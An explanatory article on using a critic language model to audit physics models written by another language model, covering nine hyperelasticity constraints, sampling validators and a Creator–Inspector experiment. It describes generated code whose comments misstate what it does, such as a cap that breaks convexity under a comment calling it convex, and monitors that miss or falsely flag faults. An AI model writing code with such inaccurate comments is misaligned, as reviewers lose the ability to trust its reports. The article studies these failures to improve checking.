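# Critic agents that check AI-written scientific models against physical constraints: what they catch and what they miss

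## Why models written by a language model need a physical check

A scientific model is a set of equations, usually written as a computer program, that predicts how some part of the world behaves. One of the simplest is the law of a spring, F = kx, where F is the force with which the spring pulls back when stretched x centimetres past its resting length, and k is a number that has to be measured for each spring. Epidemiologists use larger models to follow how people pass from susceptible to infected to recovered. Engineers use constitutive models, which calculate the stress in a material (force per unit area) from its deformation, to predict how a tyre, a seal or a piece of brain tissue responds to a load. Guan, Datta and colleagues (2026) note in *Are LLMs Ready for Neural-integrated Mechanistic Modeling?* that such mechanistic models differ from a curve drawn through data because each component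 has a clear interpretation, so a user can ask what would happen if conditions changed.

Specialists used to write scientific models by hand, often over years. Language models now write them too, as code, in minutes. Whoever writes it, an acceptable model must satisfy physical constraints, which are conditions such as conservation of energy that hold regardless of the data. A critic agent is a second language model that reads the generated model and checks it against these constraints before anyone uses it. The need for this check is not obvious at first, because generated models often fit their data very well.

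### How a language model writes a law

*LLM and Simulation as Bilevel Optimizers* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern with a system named SGA, the scientific generative agent. The language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, fills two empty slots in a short Python program, one with the adjustable numbers, such as the stiffness k, and the other with the formula that turns a deformation into a stress. An ordinary optimisation routine then tunes the numbers. It runs a physics simulation with the proposed law, compares the simulated motion with a recorded one, and shifts the numbers in the direction that reduces the mismatch, called the loss. The language model gets the five best programs so far, with their results, and proposes sixteen new ones. After five such rounds, SGA selects the program with the lowest loss.

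SGA fits data remarkably well. To rule out that the language model was reciting laws from its training text, Ma and colleagues tested it on an invented material that blends a plastic solid, a granular material and a fluid. SGA reached a loss of 0.0013, while the best of three rival methods stayed at 89. But the ranking uses no physical criterion apart from the fit. The constraint in the formal problem statement requires only that the simulator can run the proposed law, and Ma and colleagues list hand-made rules as future work.

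Other fields score generated models similarly. The benchmark of Guan and colleagues has language models write models of epidemics, lung cancer and alloy strength. It measures prediction error and the share of programs that run without crashing. That share averaged 0.69 and 0.73 for the two existing language-model methods. Neither measure would detect a program that runs and predicts well but breaks a law of nature under conditions the data don't cover.

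### A spring that pulls while at rest

Suppose someone stretches a spring by 2, 3 and 4 centimetres and measures forces of 5, 7 and 9 newtons. The law F = 1 + 2x, where x is the stretch beyond the spring's resting length, fits all three measurements exactly. Its R², the share of the variation in the measurements that a model reproduces, is 1, the highest possible value. But at x = 0 the law gives a force of 1 newton, which is wrong because a spring at its resting length exerts no force. In a simulation with this law, an unstretched spring would start to shrink on its own.

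A second law, F = 1 + 2x + (x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)/24, passes through the same three points because the extra term is zero at each of them. At x = 0 the extra term is −1, so the force is zero. Both laws have an R² of 1, and more precise readings at the same three lengths would not distinguish them. A reading near the resting length would distinguish them, and so would the fact that an unloaded spring exerts no force, which holds for every spring and needs no experiment.

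This happened when Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutive scientific generative agent (CSGA)*, gave SGA a classic set of measurements from real rubber. Its best law reached an R² of 0.98 for stretching in one direction, 0.88 for stretching in two and 0.95 for pure shear, but it predicted stress in undeformed rubber. If anything, the prompt encouraged this by inviting SGA to try "different and even non physical constitutive models".

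Their remedy, the CSGA of the title, was a richer prompt containing the training data, a hint about which quantities to build the law on, and an instruction that stress must vanish at zero deformation. The stress at rest disappeared, and the R² values rose to between 0.97 and 0.99. But the instruction addressed only the one violation the researchers had noticed. The prompt still included the line about non-physical models, and the researchers still chose among 25 runs by prediction error.

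### Three safeguards

The oldest protection is to choose equations that cannot break the constraint. If a spring law is written as F = x·g(x), where g can be any formula that stays finite, the force at rest is zero whatever data g is fitted to, so the constraint holds by construction. Constitutive artificial neural networks (CANNs) apply this idea to materials. Fixed code reduces the deformation to a few numbers, called invariants, that stay the same when the whole body turns. A neural network maps the invariants to the energy stored in the material, and the program differentiates that energy to obtain the stress. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs as designers of physics-constrained neural networks for constitutive modeling* that the differentiation rules out a material that creates energy, and that the invariants make the response independent of the observer's orientation.

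Numerical testing starts from the finished program instead. A validator is a fixed program that evaluates the generated model at chosen states and compares the results with what the constraint requires. For the spring, a single evaluation is enough to check that the force at x = 0 is zero within a small tolerance. Most constraints, however, apply to infinitely many states, and a validator can test only a sample of them. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* that a violation found this way is therefore conclusive, while a pass means only that no violation was found in the sampled states. Someone also has to write the validator for that kind of model beforehand.

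A critic agent reads the code and needs only a description of the constraint in words. It can spot the stray 1 in F = 1 + 2x without running anything and can point to the line that needs repair. But its verdict is a language model's judgement, so it may miss a violation or flag correct code.

When specialists write a network by hand, they can mostly rely on its construction to enforce the physical constraints, because the people who choose the equations also understand and check the program. That no longer holds when a language model writes the program. Tacke and colleagues argue that adherence by construction is a property of the class of models, and that only correct implementations inherit it. In the spring example, suppose a language model is meant to implement x·g(x) but passes the result through a standard neural-network layer, which in common software adds an adjustable constant unless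 the programmer switches it off. The program now computes x·g(x) + b. Fitting it to the three readings above can give g = 2 and b = 1, which is the same faulty law as before, possibly under a comment stating that the force is zero at rest.

CSGA's own output includes a law in which the step that enforces one constraint breaks another. Tacke and colleagues observe that functions of the invariants automatically respect rotations, and the law they print for synthetic rubber starts from invariants. To follow the new instruction, the language model then added a last step that subtracts the stress at rest. For a block of rubber that has turned without deforming, the code gives a stress of 2(C₁ + 2C₂)R before the last step, where C₁ and C₂ are the adjustable numbers and R is the matrix that describes the rotation. The last step subtracts 2(C₁ + 2C₂)I, where I is the matrix for "no rotation". The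 remainder, 2(C₁ + 2C₂)(R − I), is generally not zero, so the code predicts stress in a block that has only turned.

The printed law for brain tissue has the same defect for a different reason, because it computes shear stress directly from entries of the deformation matrix that also change when the sample turns. With the parameter values in the printed code, it predicts a shear stress of 0.38 for a sample that has turned 10 degrees without deforming. In the experiment, the tissue reached that stress at a shear of 0.175, close to the largest shear in the data. The law's R² values are 0.93, 1.00 and 0.99 on the three kinds of loading, but the fit could not reveal the problem because no data point described a sample that had only turned.

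In December 2025 the same group moved from formulas to whole networks. Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2025), in *Automating modeling in mechanics*, had OpenAI's o3 write a complete CANN for each material, including the code that computes the invariants and differentiates the energy. These GenCANNs matched or beat the accuracy of networks designed by specialists. The pipeline caught visible errors. Of 124 implementations, 31% had syntax errors and another 5% trained so badly that R² was negative, and the pipeline returned each of these to the language model for correction. Among the programs that passed, it selected the one with the highest R².

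The GenCANN paper credits CANNs with "strict adherence to physical constraints". That is a fair description of the hand-written networks, but not necessarily of code written by o3. Tacke and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that SGA, CSGA and GenCANN all lacked a systematic check of whether the generated models were physically admissible. They therefore paired the language model that writes the constitutive model, the Creator, with a critic agent, the Inspector, which checks each proposal against nine constraints. Without the Inspector, even the stronger of the two language models they tried as Creator produced a physically invalid model in roughly one in ten proposals.

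### Counting what an audit gets right

A critic's verdict is either a flag, meaning that the model violates the constraint, or a pass. The model itself is either faulty or sound, which makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a critic reads 100 generated spring laws, of which 10 give a force at rest, and flags 12 of them:

| | Faulty laws | Sound laws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Critic flags** | 8 correct flags | 4 false alarms | 12 |
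| **Critic passes** | 2 missed violations | 86 correct passes | 88 |
| **Total** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 8 out of 12, or 67%. Recall is the share of faulty models that the critic flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Neither number is much use alone, since a critic that flags everything has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10%. The overall share of correct verdicts is also misleading, because a critic that passes everything is right 90 times out of 100 without catching any faulty models.

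A false alarm leads to another round of writing and perhaps a needless change to a good model, while a missed violation reaches the user. In the example, 86 of the 88 models the critic let through are sound, or 98%, compared with 90% if nobody had checked. When validators decide which models count as sound, the share of sound models among those let through is the adherence rate.

Precision depends on how many of the author's laws are faulty, as well as on the critic. If the same critic, which catches 80% of faulty laws and wrongly flags 4 in every 90 sound ones, checks 100 laws of which only one is faulty, it raises on average 0.8 correct flags and 4.4 false alarms. Its precision drops from 67% to about 15%. If half the laws are faulty, its precision rises to about 95%. Low precision may therefore mean that the critic flags too many sound laws, or that the author wrote few faulty ones.

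All of this assumes that we know which models are faulty. In the Inspector experiment, validators identify them, but a validator that relies on sampling can also miss a violation. A model counted as sound may therefore be faulty, so the measured adherence rate can be too high but not too low, as Tacke and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, a flag counted as a false alarm may occasionally be correct.

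## Nine constraints on a model of rubber or tissue, and how each is tested

Rubber and soft tissue can stretch a long way and spring back. Engineers idealise them as hyperelastic, meaning that they store all the work done to deform them and return all of it on release. The Creator wrote models of rubber, human brain tissue and pig skin, and Tacke and colleagues treated all three as incompressible, meaning that they change shape but keep their volume. A strip of rubber pulled to twice its length is enough to explain most of the nine constraints.

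### From a stretched strip to a stress

The deformation gradient F is a 3×3 matrix that describes how the material around a point has stretched, sheared and turned. A short line in the undeformed body, written as the vector dX, becomes F·dX after deformation. An undeformed body has F = I, the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The determinant of F, written J, is the new volume divided by the old one, so an incompressible material always has J = 1.

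The stretch λ is the new length divided by the old, here 2. The strip must get thinner to keep its volume. Rubber has no preferred direction, so its width and thickness both shrink by a factor of 1/√λ, about 0.707. F therefore has 2, 0.707 and 0.707 on its diagonal, and their product is 1. *Uncertainty quantification in model discovery by distilling interpretable material constitutive models* (2025) also applies the 1/√λ relation to classic tests on rubber.

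F also depends on how the whole strip is rotated, which doesn't affect its energy. The matrix C = FᵀF, where Fᵀ is F with rows and columns exchanged, doesn't depend on this rotation. Rotating the stretched strip replaces F with QF, where Q is a rotation matrix, so C becomes FᵀQᵀQF, which equals FᵀF because QᵀQ = I. For the strip, C has the squared stretches 4, 0.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal.

Two numbers summarise C for a material without a preferred direction. The first invariant, I1 = tr C, is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is 5 here. The second, I2 = ½(I1² − tr(C²)), measures changes in area as I1 measures changes in length, and is 4.25 here. Both are 3 in the undeformed body. A sheet pulled to twice its size in two directions has I1 = 8.06 and I2 = 16.5, so I2 rises much more than I1 under that kind of loading.

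The strain energy Ψ is the energy stored per unit of undeformed volume. One of the simplest laws for it is the neo-Hookean law, Ψ = c(I1 − 3), where the positive number c sets the stiffness. Under this law, Ψ is zero at rest and 2c at a stretch of 2.

The stress comes from the derivative of the energy, ∂Ψ/∂F, which measures how fast Ψ rises as each entry of F increases. An incompressible material adds a pressure p that the law does not determine, because a uniform pressure does no work on a body of fixed volume. The full stress is P = ∂Ψ/∂F − pF⁻ᵀ, where F⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of F. Nothing pushes on the sides of the strip, which fixes p and gives a pull of 2c(λ − 1/λ²) along the strip, or 3.5c at a stretch of 2. The work done by this pull from λ = 1 to λ = 2 is 2c, which equals the stored energy.

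### The constraints and their reasons

The list comes from *Neural networks meet hyperelasticity* (Linden, Klein and colleagues, 2023), which collects conditions established over decades of work in mechanics. The paper also presents a neural network that satisfies eight of the nine exactly, for compressible materials too.

**Thermodynamic consistency** requires that the stress, apart from the pressure term, be the derivative of an energy, P = ∂Ψ/∂F. Under the second law, with heat left out, stored energy cannot grow faster than work is done on the material. An elastic material can undergo any deformation in reverse, which changes the sign of both rates, so the two rates must be equal.

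A law that breaks this constraint can create energy. For example, a law for a sheet might give the stresses P11 = a(λ1 − 1) + b(λ2 − 1) and P22 = a(λ2 − 1), so that a sideways stretch adds to the lengthwise pull but not the reverse. If the sheet is stretched lengthwise by an amount d, then sideways by d, then released lengthwise and finally sideways, it returns to its original shape and has delivered bd² more work than it received. Repeating this cycle could power a motor indefinitely.

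**Symmetry of the stress tensor** requires that σ = σᵀ, where σ = PFᵀ/J is the Cauchy stress, the force per unit of deformed area. Otherwise, the shear stresses on neighbouring faces of a tiny cube would not balance, and the cube would spin ever faster without any external torque.

**Objectivity**, Ψ(QF) = Ψ(F) for every rotation Q, means that turning the body after deforming it leaves the energy unchanged. **Material symmetry**, Ψ(FQᵀ) = Ψ(F), means that turning the body before deforming it also leaves the energy unchanged. Rubber must satisfy this for all rotations, because strips cut from a rubber sheet at different angles should respond the same way. Skin has fibres running mostly one way, so it need only satisfy the condition for rotations about the fibre direction and for reflections that map the fibre onto itself.

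**Polyconvexity** requires that Ψ can be written as a convex function of F, cof F and det F together, where cof F = det(F)·F⁻ᵀ. These three quantities describe changes of length, area and volume. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. The mathematician John Ball proposed polyconvexity in 1976 as a weaker alternative to convexity in F alone, which would be too strict for real materials.

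Engineers mostly want polyconvexity for a consequence called ellipticity:

(a⊗b) : ∂²Ψ/∂F∂F : (a⊗b) ≥ 0 for all directions a and b.

The matrix a⊗b describes a small disturbance in which layers of material stacked along b shift along a. The expression is the curvature of the energy under that disturbance, and it must not be negative. Wollner, Klein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concurrent enforcement of polyconvexity and true-stress-true-strain monotonicity in incompressible isotropic hyperelasticity* that ellipticity guarantees that the material is stable and that small disturbances travel through it at real wave speeds. For the neo-Hookean law, the curvature is 2c for all unit vectors a and b.

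The other four constraints are easier to state. The **growth condition** requires Ψ → ∞ as J → 0 or J → ∞, since no finite amount of energy can compress a body to zero volume or expand it without limit. **Energy normalisation**, Ψ(I) = 0, and **stress normalisation**, P(I) = 0, set the energy and stress of the undeformed body to zero. **Non-negativity**, Ψ(F) ≥ 0, rules out any deformed state with less energy than the undeformed state.

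Some specialists would add to this widely accepted list. Wollner and colleagues argue for a tenth condition, that the true stress (force per deformed area) must rise with the true (logarithmic) strain. Polyconvexity does not ensure this for compressible materials, and they know of no compressible law that satisfies both conditions for all deformations. They prove that the tenth condition follows from Ball's standard recipe for polyconvexity for a large class of incompressible laws without fibres. The neo-Hookean strip's true stress, 2c(λ² − 1/λ), rises with λ, as the tenth condition requires.

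### Spoiling a sound law

Small changes to Ψ = c(I1 − 3) break different constraints. Omitting the 3, for example, leaves Ψ = c·I1, which gives an undeformed strip an energy of 3c instead of zero. Force measurements cannot reveal this mistake, because the constant disappears in the derivative and the stresses are still correct.

The second replaces the invariant with an entry of F, giving Ψ = c(F11² − 1). For the strip at a stretch of 2, the energy is 3c. If the stretched strip turns by 90 degrees, F11 becomes 0 and the energy falls to −c, although the rotation does not deform the material. The third keeps the right formula but lets the fitting routine return a negative c. Stretching the strip then releases energy, and the strip pushes outward when someone pulls it.

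| Constraint | c(I1 − 3), c > 0 | c·I1, c > 0 | c(F11² − 1), c > 0 | c(I1 − 3), c < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic consistency | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Stress symmetry | holds | holds | broken | holds |
| Objectivity | holds | holds | broken | holds |
| Material symmetry | holds | holds | broken | holds |
| Polyconvexity | holds | holds | holds | broken |
| Growth (at J = 1) | holds | holds | holds | holds |
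| Energy normalisation | holds | broken | holds | holds |
| Stress normalisation | holds | holds | broken | holds |
| Non-negativity | holds | holds | broken | broken |

A single mistake can thus break five constraints at once, which gives a checker several chances to notice it, while forgetting the 3 gives it only one chance.

Fixing one violation can also cause others, because the constraints interact. The obvious fix for stress at rest is to subtract it, but Linden and colleagues point out that a correction written directly in F breaks objectivity, the symmetry of the stress and material symmetry. Two years later, CSGA's law for synthetic rubber contained this correction and predicted stress in a block that had only been rotated.

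### What the constraints do for predictions

Linden and colleagues measured the benefit with three small networks. One mapped F directly to the stress and enforced none of the constraints. Another computed an energy from invariants, which guarantees the first four constraints. The full network also had polyconvexity, growth and both normalisations built in. All three were trained on 15 points from a simulated compressible neo-Hookean material, pulled or squeezed in one direction to stretches between 0.8 and 1.1. The table gives their mean squared errors in kPa² on the training data and on loads outside it, including stretches of up to 4.

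| Load | No constraints | First four | All but non-negativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.195 | 0.00013 | 0.00004 |
| Larger stretch, one direction | 94,300 | 126,000 | 621 |
| Stretch in two directions | 135,000 | 624,000 | 4,110 |
| Simple shear | 806,000 | 56,500 | 0.00002 |

The unconstrained network predicted almost no shear stress in a sheared block, because every shear stress in its training data was zero. The network with only the first four constraints did worse than the unconstrained one by this measure on two of the three new loads.

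In another test, they added 100 kPa to every stress in a training set, as a badly zeroed instrument might. The unconstrained network reproduced the shifted data almost perfectly, with an error of 2.87 kPa². The full network kept the stress at zero when the material was undeformed and had an error of 2,770 kPa². Choosing the network with the better fit would therefore have meant choosing the one that reproduced the false offset.

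The constraints make the model somewhat less flexible. For a material with fibres, adding the later constraints raised the typical error roughly tenfold, though the median stayed below 0.4%. For a material without fibres, the full network was about as accurate as the one with only the first four constraints.

### Incompressible materials, with and without fibres

Some of the nine constraints are trivial for an incompressible material. For example, the growth condition describes what happens as the volume approaches zero or infinity, but an incompressible material's volume never changes (J = 1). The validator for this condition therefore returns a pass without running the model.

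For an incompressible material without fibres, stress normalisation also holds automatically. At rest, the derivative of any energy built on I1 and I2 is a multiple of the identity I, as in 2cI for the neo-Hookean law, and the pressure cancels it. Non-negativity follows from constraints already in place. The squared stretches multiply to 1, so their average is at least 1 and I1 is at least 3. The same bound holds for I2. An energy that is zero at rest and rises with both invariants therefore cannot be negative.

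Neither guarantee holds for a material with fibres. A model of skin needs two further invariants: I4, the squared stretch along the fibre, and I5, the squared change in area of a cross-section perpendicular to it. Both equal 1 at rest, but I4 drops below 1 when the fibre shortens. If Ψ = c(I1 − 3) + c(I4 − 1) and the material is compressed along the fibre to 0.9 of its length, the first term gives 0.03c and the second −0.19c, so the energy is negative. The law also predicts a stress of 2c along the fibre at rest, which a pressure acting equally in all directions cannot cancel.

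Adding c(I5 − 1) repairs both faults in this simple case, but a network may combine the invariants in far more complicated ways. The Creator must therefore write code that makes the stress at rest zero. Tacke and colleagues hold that in general only numerical testing can establish non-negativity for such materials. Linden and colleagues also had to check non-negativity by sampling in their compressible networks. They varied the stretches between 1/10 and 10 and found only positive energies. Even for the compressible neo-Hookean law, they knew of no earlier proof and had to supply one.

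### How the validators work

Tacke and colleagues wrote one validator per constraint. The normalisation checks evaluate the trained model once, at F = I, and allow a deviation of 0.001 from zero. That limit does not scale with the stiffness, so the faulty law Ψ = c·I1 would pass if c were below 0.00033 in the units of the data.

Most of the other validators use a base set of about 35 volume-preserving deformations. It contains strips at stretches from 0.5 to 3, sheets stretched equally in two directions by factors from 0.7 to 2, several kinds of shear, and a few combinations. For skin, the set grows to about 53 because the original deformations never shear the material out of its plane. The validators for stress symmetry and non-negativity check each deformation in turn. Where two values should agree, the validators usually accept a difference of up to 0.1%, or up to 0.0001 for values close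 to zero.

To test objectivity, the program follows every deformation in the base set with each of nine rotations and compares Ψ(QF) with Ψ(F), which makes about 315 comparisons. To test material symmetry, it applies the rotation before the deformation. For rubber and brain tissue it adds nine reflections, although no load can turn a body into its mirror image.

Skin needs an extra step because the model learns the fibre direction from the data. The validator stretches the material at 36 angles in the plane and uses the pattern of energies to find up to six possible fibre directions. The model passes if its energy has the required symmetry about at least one of them. A model with no fibre direction also passes, since it is symmetric about every axis.

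The test of thermodynamic consistency applies closed loops of deformation to the model, in 200 small steps per segment, and adds up the work. One loop includes stretches in one and two directions. Another adds shear and a 45-degree rotation, and skin models are also tested on a third loop with out-of-plane shear. The net work must stay within 1% of the total work along the loop. For the sheet described earlier, the surplus work is 4.8% of the total if b is a tenth of a, so the model fails, but it passes on that loop if b is a hundredth of a, because the surplus is then only 0.5%.

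Further checks narrow this gap. The stress must return to its starting value. This check detects programs whose output depends on earlier calls. Two different routes to the same deformation must require the same work to within 0.1%. At every step along both routes, the work must also match the change in Ψ to within 1%.

Polyconvexity has no practical numerical test, so the validator checks ellipticity instead. For rubber and brain tissue, it starts with a 50 × 50 grid of stretch combinations and discards the extreme ones, keeping stretches up to 7.4 for rubber and 2.2 for brain tissue. At each remaining state, it computes the second derivative of Ψ and evaluates the curvature for 40,000 pairs of directions, combining 200 choices of a with 200 of b. For skin, it uses a coarser grid and applies the stretches at 17 orientations relative to the fibre. It ignores negative values smaller in magnitude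 than about 0.1% of the largest curvature at that state, because rounding errors would otherwise cause provably polyconvex models to fail.

### How much a pass is worth

A violation at a single state proves that a model breaks a constraint, but a pass shows only that the constraint holds at the states sampled. For example, the law c(F11² − 1) gives an asymmetric stress only when the entry F21 or F31 is nonzero, so a stress symmetry test that sampled only shears with both entries at zero would miss the asymmetry. The objectivity test would still catch the faulty law.

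Failing the ellipticity test proves that the energy is not polyconvex, but it does not prove that the incompressible material would be unstable. An incompressible body can undergo only disturbances that keep its volume constant, while the validator tests all disturbances. Tacke and colleagues chose this stricter test deliberately, because the Creator has instructions to make the energy polyconvex.

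They defend the sampling on three grounds. First, the programs would satisfy the constraints if written correctly, so the validators only have to find coding mistakes, not certify an arbitrary function. Second, strain energies are smooth, so a mistake should cause violations across a whole region of deformations, which a dense sample is unlikely to miss. Third, the sampled states extend far beyond both the data and ordinary use.

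The first argument holds for mistakes such as a missing constant or a misplaced matrix entry, which usually show up almost everywhere. The second does not account for regions that the whole sample misses. This is why states and loops were added for skin. Without out-of-plane shear, the validator would miss a fault confined to that kind of shear, however densely it sampled the plane.

The third holds for brain tissue but is doubtful for rubber pulled in one direction. The experimental rubber data come from measurements that L. R. G. Treloar published in 1944. His series for stretching in one direction, reprinted in *Methodical Fitting for Mathematical Models of Rubber-like Materials* (2016), runs to a stretch of 7.6. The ellipticity grid ends at 7.4 and the base set at 3, so neither extends beyond the data for this kind of load, unless the 15 points per test that Tacke and colleagues used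 leave out the upper end of Treloar's series.

One of the published models also undermines the argument from smoothness. Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger of the two language models in the experiment, wrote a rubber model that passed every validator, and Tacke and colleagues print the code. The energy includes the term w₂(eʸ − 1 − y), where y = w₁(I1 − 3) and the weights w₁ and w₂ come from the fit. This term is convex and rises with I1, as polyconvexity requires here. But to avoid numerical overflow, the program caps y at 10. Beyond the cap the term stays constant, so its contribution to the stress drops abruptly to zero. Unless the fit has set one of the weights to zero, the energy has a downward kink there and is not polyconvex, although a comment in the code describes all these functions as convex and smooth.

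With w₁ = 0.25, the top of the program's range of starting values, the cap takes effect at a stretch of about 6.5. In the finished model, that point depends on the fitted weights. Comparing the slope of the energy at two neighbouring deformations, one on each side of the kink, would reveal the drop in slope. A finer grid would not, because the validator computes the curvature only at single points and the curvature is non-negative on both sides.

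## When the inspector is told only the names of the constraints

In the main Creator–Inspector experiment, the same language model played both roles, either Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The Creator's prompt stated what each of the nine constraints requires, and the Inspector's prompt added practical hints for checking them. To test how much the results depended on these explanations, Tacke and colleagues repeated the experiment in the revised version of their paper with prompts that only name the constraints. Given only the name "growth condition", for example, the Inspector has to rely on its training to determine what the condition requires and whether it matters for the material.

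The tests used the synthetic rubber, an invented material whose exact formula is known. Each configuration produced 30 models, three from each of ten runs. The table gives the adherence rates, with the number of models that passed every validator in brackets.

| Configuration | Constraints explained | Names only |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, Creator alone | 90% (27) | 83% (25) |
| Opus, Creator and Inspector | 100% (30) | 0% (0) |
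| Opus, Inspector can run the validators | 97% (29) | 90% (27) |
| Kimi, Creator alone | 47% (14) | 0% (0) |
| Kimi, Creator and Inspector | 57% (17) | 30% (9) |
| Kimi, Inspector can run the validators | 87% (26) | 77% (23) |

All six rates fell, but three fell by only two or three models, which could easily be chance. The three models in a run are also successive revisions of one another, so they provide less evidence than three separate attempts would. The drops from 30 to 0 for the Opus pair and from 14 to 0 for Kimi's Creator are far too large to be chance.

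By the validators' count, adding an Inspector that was given only the constraints' names helped Kimi but hurt Opus, the stronger author. Kimi's count rose from 0 to 9, while Opus's fell from 25 to 0.

### How thirty models came to fail

The Opus Creator's first drafts were mostly sound, judging by its score when working alone, but the Inspector flagged constraints that they satisfied, most often ellipticity, the growth condition, stress normalisation and non-negativity. The pipeline returns a flagged model to the Creator for correction, along with the Inspector's reasons, and exports a model only after the Inspector passes it. In nearly every round, the Creator responded by adding a term to the energy that depends on the volume ratio J, which Tacke and colleagues describe as "a volumetric term based on det(F)". The Inspector then passed the model, but all 30 exported models failed the validator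 for material symmetry.

The four constraints that the Inspector doubted most hold for these models because the volume of the rubber cannot change. If it could, the same formulas could break all four. The neo-Hookean law Ψ = c(I1 − 3) shows this for three of them. For ellipticity, the table uses the energy (I1 − 3)², because Linden and colleagues point out that such a term is safely polyconvex only where I1 cannot fall below 3, which a fixed volume guarantees. The table's squeezed block has shrunk to 0.9 of its length in every direction, which gives I1 = 2.43.

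| Flagged constraint | Volume fixed | Volume free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth condition | Nothing to test, since J is always 1 | Energy falls to −3c as the block shrinks to nothing |
| Stress normalisation | The pressure cancels the 2cI at rest | A stress of 2cI remains at rest |
| Non-negativity | I1 is at least 3, so the energy is never negative | Energy of −0.57c in the squeezed block |
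| Ellipticity | Curvature of (I1 − 3)² is never negative | Curvature of −2.28 in the squeezed block, for perpendicular unit vectors a and b |

The neo-Hookean law satisfies the other five constraints whether or not the volume can change. The Inspector's flags therefore suggest that it treated the rubber as compressible. Giving only the name "growth condition" can lead to this mistake, because the condition only has a purpose if the volume can change. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of flags, and checking the conversation logs between the two agents would test it.

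The Creator's remedy fits the same explanation. Linden and colleagues add volume terms on purpose in their networks for compressible materials. One of them, (J + 1/J − 2)², enforces the growth condition. Another, −n(J − 1), cancels the stress at rest, with the number n calculated from the slopes of the energy in the undeformed state. For the neo-Hookean law, n is 2c, so the corrected energy is

Ψ = c(I1 − 3) − 2c(J − 1).

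This correction is necessary in a compressible material but has no effect in an incompressible one, where the added energy is zero because J is 1. The added stress is −2cF⁻ᵀ, which has the same form as the pressure term −pF⁻ᵀ, so the pressure p drops by 2c to compensate. A strip at a stretch of 2 still stores 2c and pulls with 3.5c. The same is true of any added function of J that is zero at J = 1. Fitting to data cannot reveal such a term either, because it leaves every predicted stress in the data unchanged.

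### A violation that only a mirror image reveals

A term that depends only on det(F) cannot break material symmetry under a rotation. The validator compares Ψ(FQᵀ) with Ψ(F). A rotation Q has a determinant of 1, so det(FQᵀ) equals det(F), and the term keeps its value however the Creator wrote it. If the volume term made the models fail, as Tacke and colleagues report, the models cannot have failed on a rotation.

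That leaves the nine reflections that the validator also applies to rubber. A reflection, such as the matrix with 1, 1 and −1 on its diagonal, has a determinant of −1, so it turns J = 1 into J = −1. For the corrected neo-Hookean law, this raises the added term −2c(J − 1) from 0 to 4c, and the energy of the strip at a stretch of 2 rises from 2c to 6c.

In a state with J = −1, the material has become its own mirror image, which no load can cause. The models therefore failed at states that rubber never reaches.

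Whether a volume term fails there depends on whether the program calculates J as det(F) or as the square root of det(C). Since det(C) is the square of det(F), the root is always positive, and a reflection does not change it. The table shows both versions for a few plausible terms, where κ is a positive number that sets their strength.

| Added term | Value for real rubber | Mirror image, J = det(F) | Mirror image, J = √det(C) |
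|---|---|---|---|
| κ(J − 1)² | 0 | 4κ | 0 |
| κ(J + 1/J − 2)² | 0 | 16κ | 0 |
| −2c(J − 1) | 0 | 4c | 0 |
| κ(ln J)² | 0 | undefined | 0 |

Two programs that agree on every deformation a real body can undergo may thus receive opposite verdicts.

The reflections may not test anything physical in rubber. An energy that satisfies objectivity can depend on F only through C = FᵀF and the sign of det(F). Every reflection in three dimensions is a rotation multiplied by −1, and replacing F with −F leaves C unchanged but reverses the sign of det(F). So once a model has passed the objectivity test and the rotations in the symmetry test, a reflection can reveal only whether the energy depends on that sign, which is always positive for real bodies.

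The convention comes from the mathematical literature. Linden and colleagues define the energy only for deformations with det(F) > 0 and require objectivity only for rotations, but they give rubber a material symmetry group that includes reflections as well as rotations. Taken literally, this symmetry requirement involves states with det(F) < 0, for which they have not defined an energy. Their own formulas avoid the problem because they use invariants of C. They define J as det(F) when they introduce the deformation and as √det(C) when they build the network, which are equal when det(F) is positive. But a language model that copies their volume terms would fail the validator if it computed J as det(F) and pass if it used √det(C).

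Testing reflections is still useful for checking whether the code follows the prescribed form. Tacke and colleagues told the Creator to build its energies on invariants, and a failed reflection test shows that the program also uses something else. But the failure is much weaker evidence that the model is physically inadmissible, and a reader would naturally take an adherence rate of 0% to mean that it is.

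Leaving reflections out of the symmetry test could reverse the result. Tacke and colleagues write that all 30 models "violate exactly this constraint". If they mean that the models violated no other, a validator that applied only rotations would have passed all 30. The Inspector's 30 missed violations would then count as correct verdicts, and the pair would have scored 100%. According to the paper, the code and the logs are public, so rerunning the test without reflections would show whether the result changes. The same rerun would be worth doing for the main experiment, where material symmetry was Kimi's most frequent violation.

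### What a false alarm costs

Tacke and colleagues attribute the collapse to how one language model, Opus, behaves under poor prompts. They argue that its tendency to doubt sound models is a useful caution when the prompts include full explanations, but harmful when they don't. They do not blame the pairing of a Creator with an Inspector, since nothing similar happened with Kimi, whose Inspector repaired far more than it broke. They conclude more broadly that the prompts supply the knowledge of mechanics and deserve as much care as the rest of the system.

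The experiment supports the claim about the prompts, because the Opus pair went from 30 passes to none when only the prompts changed. The comparison with Kimi is less convincing. Kimi's Creator, working alone, produced no models that passed, so its Inspector could hardly have made the results worse.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of drafts that are sound, r the share of faulty drafts that get repaired because of the Inspector, and s the share of sound drafts that get spoiled because of it. The share of sound models at the end is

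a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

For Kimi, a was about 0, so the observed 30% depends only on r, which must be about 0.3. The result can't be used to estimate s. For Opus, a was about 0.83. Even an Inspector that got every faulty draft repaired would have done more harm than good if it had also spoiled more than about one sound draft in five. For an author whose drafts are sound 99% of the time, the limit is about one in 99. So as language models get better at writing scientific models, false alarms from their critics matter more relative to the faults left to catch.

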